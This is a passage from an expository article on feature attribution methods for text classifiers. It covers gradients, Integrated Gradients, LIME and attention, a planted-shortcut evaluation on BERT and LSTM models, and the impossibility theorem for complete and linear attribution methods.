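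Bastings and Filippova favor methods such as gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion over attention, mainly because these methods typically cover the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe one point in that computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, because if gradients are good enough to be the standard, researchers could use them instead. They don't find it persuasive that attention takes little compute, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

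This case doesn't depend on any correlation, because even if attention agreed perfectly with gradients, a developer could use the gradients instead. I think that makes it stronger than the argument from weak agreement.

The weak point in Bastings and Filippova's argument is that a method built to measure importance can still measure it badly. They acknowledge that some of these methods are unreliable and don't endorse a particular one, so the developer still has to choose. The comparison doesn't always favor the alternatives to attention, which did better than Integrated Gradients in some of the later removal tests. Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention may be useful for other goals. In one experiment they cite, people finished a task faster with supervised attention than with random or unsupervised attention.

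### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Disagreement can't show which method is wrong, and even strong agreement may not confirm that either method is right. For example, on the BiLSTM, Neely and colleagues measured a τ of 0.94 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP on IMDb and 0.97 on SST-2.

Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients use almost the same formula, except that Grad-SHAP averages the gradients at random points instead of evenly spaced ones. If both use the same single baseline, Grad-SHAP's scores approach those of Integrated Gradients as the number of random points grows. In that case, a τ of 0.97 between them shows mainly that the random sampling added little noise.

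The two methods also share errors. For min(a, b) with a baseline of 0, both give all the credit to the smaller input. Yet Grad-SHAP is supposed to estimate Shapley values, which divide the credit equally.

The agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM is better evidence, because these methods work differently and are less likely to make the same mistake.

### Planting the answer

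Disagreement is easier to resolve if somebody knows the right answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a movie review sentence in which the gradient's L2 norm gives "eastwood" the highest score of any word. Gradient × input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in between. A developer who suspects that BERT has linked the name to a label can't tell which heatmap is correct.

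They therefore planted words that decide the label:

1. Choose a rule, for example that the made-up token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
2. Copy some texts from a dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and label the copies by the rule. Add them to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts with planted tokens.
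5. If the first model gets nearly all of them right and the second does no better than chance, explain the first model's predictions and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the labels right, and those trained on the original data got 50%. The other words in these texts therefore didn't help predict the labels, so the models trained on mixed data must have relied on the planted tokens.

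Besides the one-token rule, the researchers used two rules that need two tokens. In one, "#0" or "#1" affects the label only if a third special token is also present. In the other, the order of "#0" and "#1" decides the label. Real shortcuts can also depend on more than one token. Earlier studies found that when a movie review contains a rating such as "7 / 10", the rest of the review has little effect on BERT's prediction.

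The table shows precision, the share of the top one or two tokens (depending on the rule) that were planted. Each range covers two sets of movie reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 |
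| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.28–0.79 | 0.14–0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The L2 norm of the gradient was the best choice for BERT but one of the worst for the LSTM with two tokens. Gradient × input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. LIME was more consistent, but it needed 3,000 forward passes per text. A precision near 0.5 can mean that a method finds one token of the pair and misses the other. On the toxic comments, someone using the LSTM's gradients would have had to read down to the 26th word on average to find both tokens of the "third token" rule.

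On BERT, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had identical precision in all nine combinations of dataset and rule, but on average they found only 44% of the planted tokens. Someone who compared these two methods would see them agree and might trust both.

This is probably because BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before the first layer. Shrinking the whole embedding towards zero therefore barely changes the output until the embedding reaches zero. Ranking the words by gradient then gives the same order at every point along the path as at the original text. Gradient × input measures the slope along this path, where the output is nearly flat, so its scores may be mostly rounding error.

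The padding baseline did even worse on BERT with two tokens. Neely and colleagues used the same baseline for DistilBERT, so some of the low agreement they found may come from a bad baseline rather than a deeper difference between the methods.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test attention, occlusion or DeepLIFT, and they trained each model only once. Planted tokens are also unusually easy to find, because they alone determine the label. A method that finds "#0" might still miss weak evidence spread over a whole review, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.

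### What complete and linear methods can't guarantee

Planted tokens show how a method performs on particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a method can guarantee for every model in a large class. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** as with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline (or the average over several baselines).
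- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Attention weights aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It doesn't apply to plain gradients or LIME either.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one input changes by at most δ. The theorem first requires that the input can vary continuously over this range and that at least part of the baseline lies outside it. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside the range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition.

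The user then looks at the scores and decides between two possible behaviors, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the guaranteed chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of being right when the second is true. The theorem states that for any way of deciding from the scores alone,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

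Three small models, each with one input, show why. The input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about inputs from 1.5 to 2.5. Each model's output is linear between the values in the table.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Score | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

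With only one input, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Models A and B therefore get the same score, even though raising the input raises A's output and lowers B's. Models A and C behave identically near the input, but A scores 1 and C scores 0. The gradient correctly describes how all three outputs change, but only for input changes small enough to stay on the same straight segment. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because a rich class of models includes some that depend on just one input.

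So a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising an input raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that changing the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that nevertheless took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured risk to patients.

The guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, so the theorem doesn't show how well these methods do on ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images. They didn't test text models.

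The theorem also doesn't cover every question a user might ask. For example, it doesn't cover replacing an input with its baseline value, because the baseline would then lie within the range of interest. Each score in the table correctly gives the change in output between 0 and 2, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an answer about some other change.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on altered inputs to answer the question directly. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε within the range δ, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. With n random trials, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

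1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for 92%. Testing ten inputs jointly takes an estimated total of about 20,000 trials for just over 90%. But someone who only wants to know whether the verdict on the movie review depends on "waste" can delete the word and try a few substitutes, which takes only a handful of forward passes.
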